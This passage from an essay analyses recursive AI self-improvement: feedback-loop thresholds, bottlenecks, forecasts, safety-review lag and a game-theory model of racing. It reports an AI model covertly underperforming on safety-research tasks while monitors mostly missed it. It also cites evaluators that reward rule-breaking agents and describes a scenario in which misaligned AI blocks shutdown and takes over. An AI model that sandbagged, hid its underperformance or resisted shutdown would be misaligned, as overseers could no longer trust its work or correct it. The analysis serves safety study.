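Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

In the simple growth model, R equals λ/β, so if λ is 1 and β is 0.8, R is 1.25. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or chips can make progress faster without changing R, so fast progress doesn't show that R is above 1. R can also be above 1 without fast progress, so a company's R could pass 1 some time before anyone noticed an acceleration.

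Burtsev's model adds the delay before an improvement reaches the next system. If R is 1.25, an extra gain takes about three development cycles to double. With six-month cycles, that is at least 19 months, however many chips the company buys. Cutting the cycle to three months would halve the time. A company or regulator could therefore slow an acceleration by lengthening the cycle.

An acceleration can also end. Suppose a research approach has a limit at x = 1, and the difficulty of further progress is σ = 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and is 0.75 at the halfway point. Once R is below 1, progress continues, but improvements no longer amplify one another. A new approach could move the limit and restart the acceleration.

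Studying one company at a time could miss the acceleration. Suppose that when either of two companies gains 1, it gains a further 0.7 in the next cycle and its rival gains 0.4 through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone. But if both gain 1, each gains 1.1 in the next cycle, 0.7 from its own progress and 0.4 from its rival's.

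### METR's estimate of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, tried to put numbers on the loop. They divide it into three links and multiply them. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. They estimate the effect of software on capability at 6.5, based on scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the speed-up to feed on itself, the effect of capability on research productivity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

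The best available estimate is lower than that. Scores had risen 16 points since the launch of Claude Code, and Anthropic's staff thought in March 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Even that is probably too high, partly because labour is only one input to research.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make the return to research about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would exceed it. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, as OpenAI's heavier use of coding agents suggests, the threshold would be higher. The 9% is also an average since February 2025, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones.

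The calculation is more useful for showing companies what to measure than for settling whether the speed-up would feed on itself. The link between capability and research effort is the most uncertain. A swap test for a whole research team could measure it by keeping the problem, staff and chips the same while using successive models. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of its economists write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration and don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming.

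### Nothing else holds progress back

The best-known recent extrapolation assumes that no bottleneck intervenes. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the passage in which Cotra makes it. About a year's worth of progress took AI from modestly speeding up research to roughly doubling the pace. At the new pace, the same amount of progress takes six months and doubles the pace again. The next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks. Since

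6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12

the series reaches infinite capability within a year. Cotra calls the calculation naive and expects software to hit a ceiling first, but thinks the ceiling is very far away.

In the growth model, this series requires a much larger feedback effect than the one used in the table above. If a year's worth of progress makes software three times as efficient, λ − β has to be about 0.63 for the pace to double with each year's worth of progress. Projecting the series forward also assumes that feedback caused the first doubling and will cause the next one, but a one-off gain from coding agents would look the same so far.

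Other forecasters also moved their dates forward after METR's report:

- The AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the present speed-up from AI five months ahead of that scenario. All of the project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI.
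- Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, gives superintelligence within a year about a one in three chance, according to Häggström, and thinks it more likely than not within three years.
- The safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports.

These forecasts were all made in response to the same measurement, so they don't independently confirm one another. Earlier forecasts also had very wide ranges. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* put artificial superintelligence in April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

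The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Earlier work co-written by Erdil and cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that past returns to software research were too low for an acceleration without other feedback loops. It also argued that a lack of good data could hold AI back.

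Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If labour and chips count equally, as in Cotra's model, ten times the labour with the same chips makes discovery about 3.2 times as fast. If every idea needs a fixed amount of chip time and the chips are already fully used, ten times the labour adds nothing. A study of which assumption is closer to the truth was inconclusive.

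Better software can relieve the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. That helps less if researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the leading ones, which keep growing. Companies can also spend the revenue from better AI on more chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but data centres take time to build and need local consent. Opposition from residents stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

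According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. A shortage that begins to matter at five times the old pace might not be visible at twice the old pace, even in the full analysis.

**Research judgement.** Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If research judgement remains one of the open-ended tasks where AI lags, experiments that are easy to run will leave people with more and more results to assess.

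In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate in Asterisk, Cotra asked Narayanan what would count as a preview of more capable AI. Narayanan answered that an agent that could reliably plan a wedding would be very convincing, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He had seen no sign that computation could provide that reliability without new ideas. Both sides thus agree on some of the evidence that would matter, but disagree about how soon it will arrive.

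**Human institutions.** Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. A hospital may take years to reorganise around a tool that a company built in a month. This is a good reason to expect slow effects on the economy, but a weaker reason to expect slow AI research, because the self-improvement loop runs inside a few companies that adopt their own models at once. Slow adoption by customers would restrain the loop mainly by leaving those companies less money for chips. The regulators, courts and legislatures that would have to respond to a dangerous system are also slow.

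Chips seem the most likely of these to limit an acceleration, since everyone in the debate accepts that experiments need them. How soon they would limit it is unknown. If they did so only after research had become ten times as fast, they would prevent an infinite explosion, but there would still be a very dangerous year or two.

### People lose the time or ability to correct what is built

Fast progress would do less harm if people could correct each model before it helped build the next, but they might not be able to, for several reasons.

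Gong and colleagues compare recursive self-improvement to evolution. An evaluator that rewards finished work and overlooks broken rules will keep favouring agents that break them, and later versions will inherit that behaviour. In other experiments they cite, one model passed a trait to another through training data that showed no sign of it. Deleting the model where a flaw began might therefore leave the flaw in every system trained on that model's output.

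Suppose each new model has one serious flaw and the tests catch 95% of such flaws. Over ten generations, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The risk of missing a flaw builds up with each generation. If a new generation appears every six months, ten generations take five years, and people have time to discover the flaw in use. With a new generation every month, the same risk builds up in ten months. The risk is higher still if an undetected flaw weakens the tests for the next model. Gong and colleagues recommend independent checks on each update and records of what each system inherited, so that developers can trace a fault and undo it.

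If AI development speeds up, safety reviews may not keep pace. A safety team that needs two months to investigate a problem can finish before the next model if models arrive every six months. If they arrive every month, the company will have trained two more by the time the team finishes. The company could delay training until the investigation is done, but a competitor might continue training its own models.

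Keeping a person in charge of approvals may not help much. Conitzer points out that judges deciding bail may find it hard to overrule a program that labels someone high-risk. It would be much harder to disagree with a superhuman AI about whether an even more capable AI is safe.

Many researchers hope that AI will speed up safety research along with everything else. Agents have already beaten people on some safety problems that a program can score. But OpenAI found that a model can covertly do this work badly. Its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. An earlier model showed essentially no gap.

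The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The danger is the concealment, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI has not fully identified. The finding does not show that the model was trying to take control or sabotage its successor. But a company that relied on such a model could have weaker safety research than it thought, while its capabilities research continued at full speed.

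Conitzer doubts that fully automating safety research could solve the problem. If people hand all of it to an AI, building that AI is the last safety work they do, and they have to get it right without being able to correct it later. Conitzer still thinks some automated safety research would be better than none if companies went ahead anyway.

Faster progress would shorten the warning before dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose a company treats one level of capability as a warning sign because it normally comes a year before a dangerous one. The company would have six months' notice at twice the usual pace of progress, and about five weeks at ten times the pace. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* adds that the acceleration could come just as new dangerous abilities emerge and established safety methods stop working.

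### From acceleration to catastrophe

Cotra and Shlegeris worry about a scenario in which a company builds a model whose goals differ from those it intended, and its tests do not detect the difference. The company has the model do most of its research, including work on its successors' training and safety tests. Within months, the successors are far better than people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design. By the time the company discovers the problem, the systems can prevent anyone from shutting them down.

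Cotra expects that AI at the end of such a process could quickly develop new weapons and easily overpower human civilisation. Cotra thinks a seriously misaligned AI of this kind would probably disempower humanity, which could lead to extinction. Shlegeris thinks a takeover would be likely because developers do not seem to know how to give AI human values.

Developers might interrupt this route by finding the flaw, keeping the systems away from critical equipment or ending their use in research. Progress might also level off before AI could overpower anyone. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 to be low, so the argument is about where the process could lead.

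Even a temporary burst of progress could take AI past the point where people can control it, even if limited chips or harder problems then ended the burst. The speed-up could also be dangerous if the AI were aligned. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could become a very large difference in power between companies or countries, and whoever held that power could misuse it.

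Agreeing on the conditions for going ahead is difficult because people imagine different outcomes. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group on these conditions at an event held by FAR.AI, a safety non-profit. The proposals ranged from repairing security holes to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Some members pictured a stronger version of today's software, while others pictured AI that runs robot factories, or AI whose ideas people could not understand at all. Better cybersecurity would help with stronger software but might do nothing about AI that people could not understand.

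### The incentive to start first

Companies often argue that they must go ahead because a competitor will. Conitzer tests this argument with a game between two players, each of whom can start recursive self-improvement or hold back. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, but each process started causes expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

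Conitzer also considers a version in which a second process adds no danger. This would be true if self-improving AI were either always fatal or always safe and nobody knew which. If both players start, each then gets 1 − *r*.

| Expected damage | If the dangers add up | If a second process adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| *r* = 3/4 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain |
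| *r* = 3/2 | Neither starts | Each starts only if it expects the other to |

Only one of these six cases is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting, no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. In that case, a promise to hold back would need enforcement, because each side would gain by breaking it.

Conitzer compares the bottom right-hand case to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one lit candle is enough to burn the house down. A tenant who expects the neighbour to light candles might as well enjoy some too. But if each could be sure that the other would not, neither would want to. Verifying that nobody has started might therefore be enough, without any punishment. Conitzer suggests that companies could drift into the bad outcome out of habit, since they are used to everyone pushing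 ahead with less dangerous systems.

The game leaves out the possibility that companies disagree about the damage, or that a lead is worth more to one than to another. It also assumes a single moment at which a company starts, which may not exist unless regulators or the companies define one. The disagreement about damage may be the hardest of these problems to resolve. A company that estimates *r* at 1/4 gains by starting in both versions of the game, so proof that its rivals were holding back would not persuade it to do the same.
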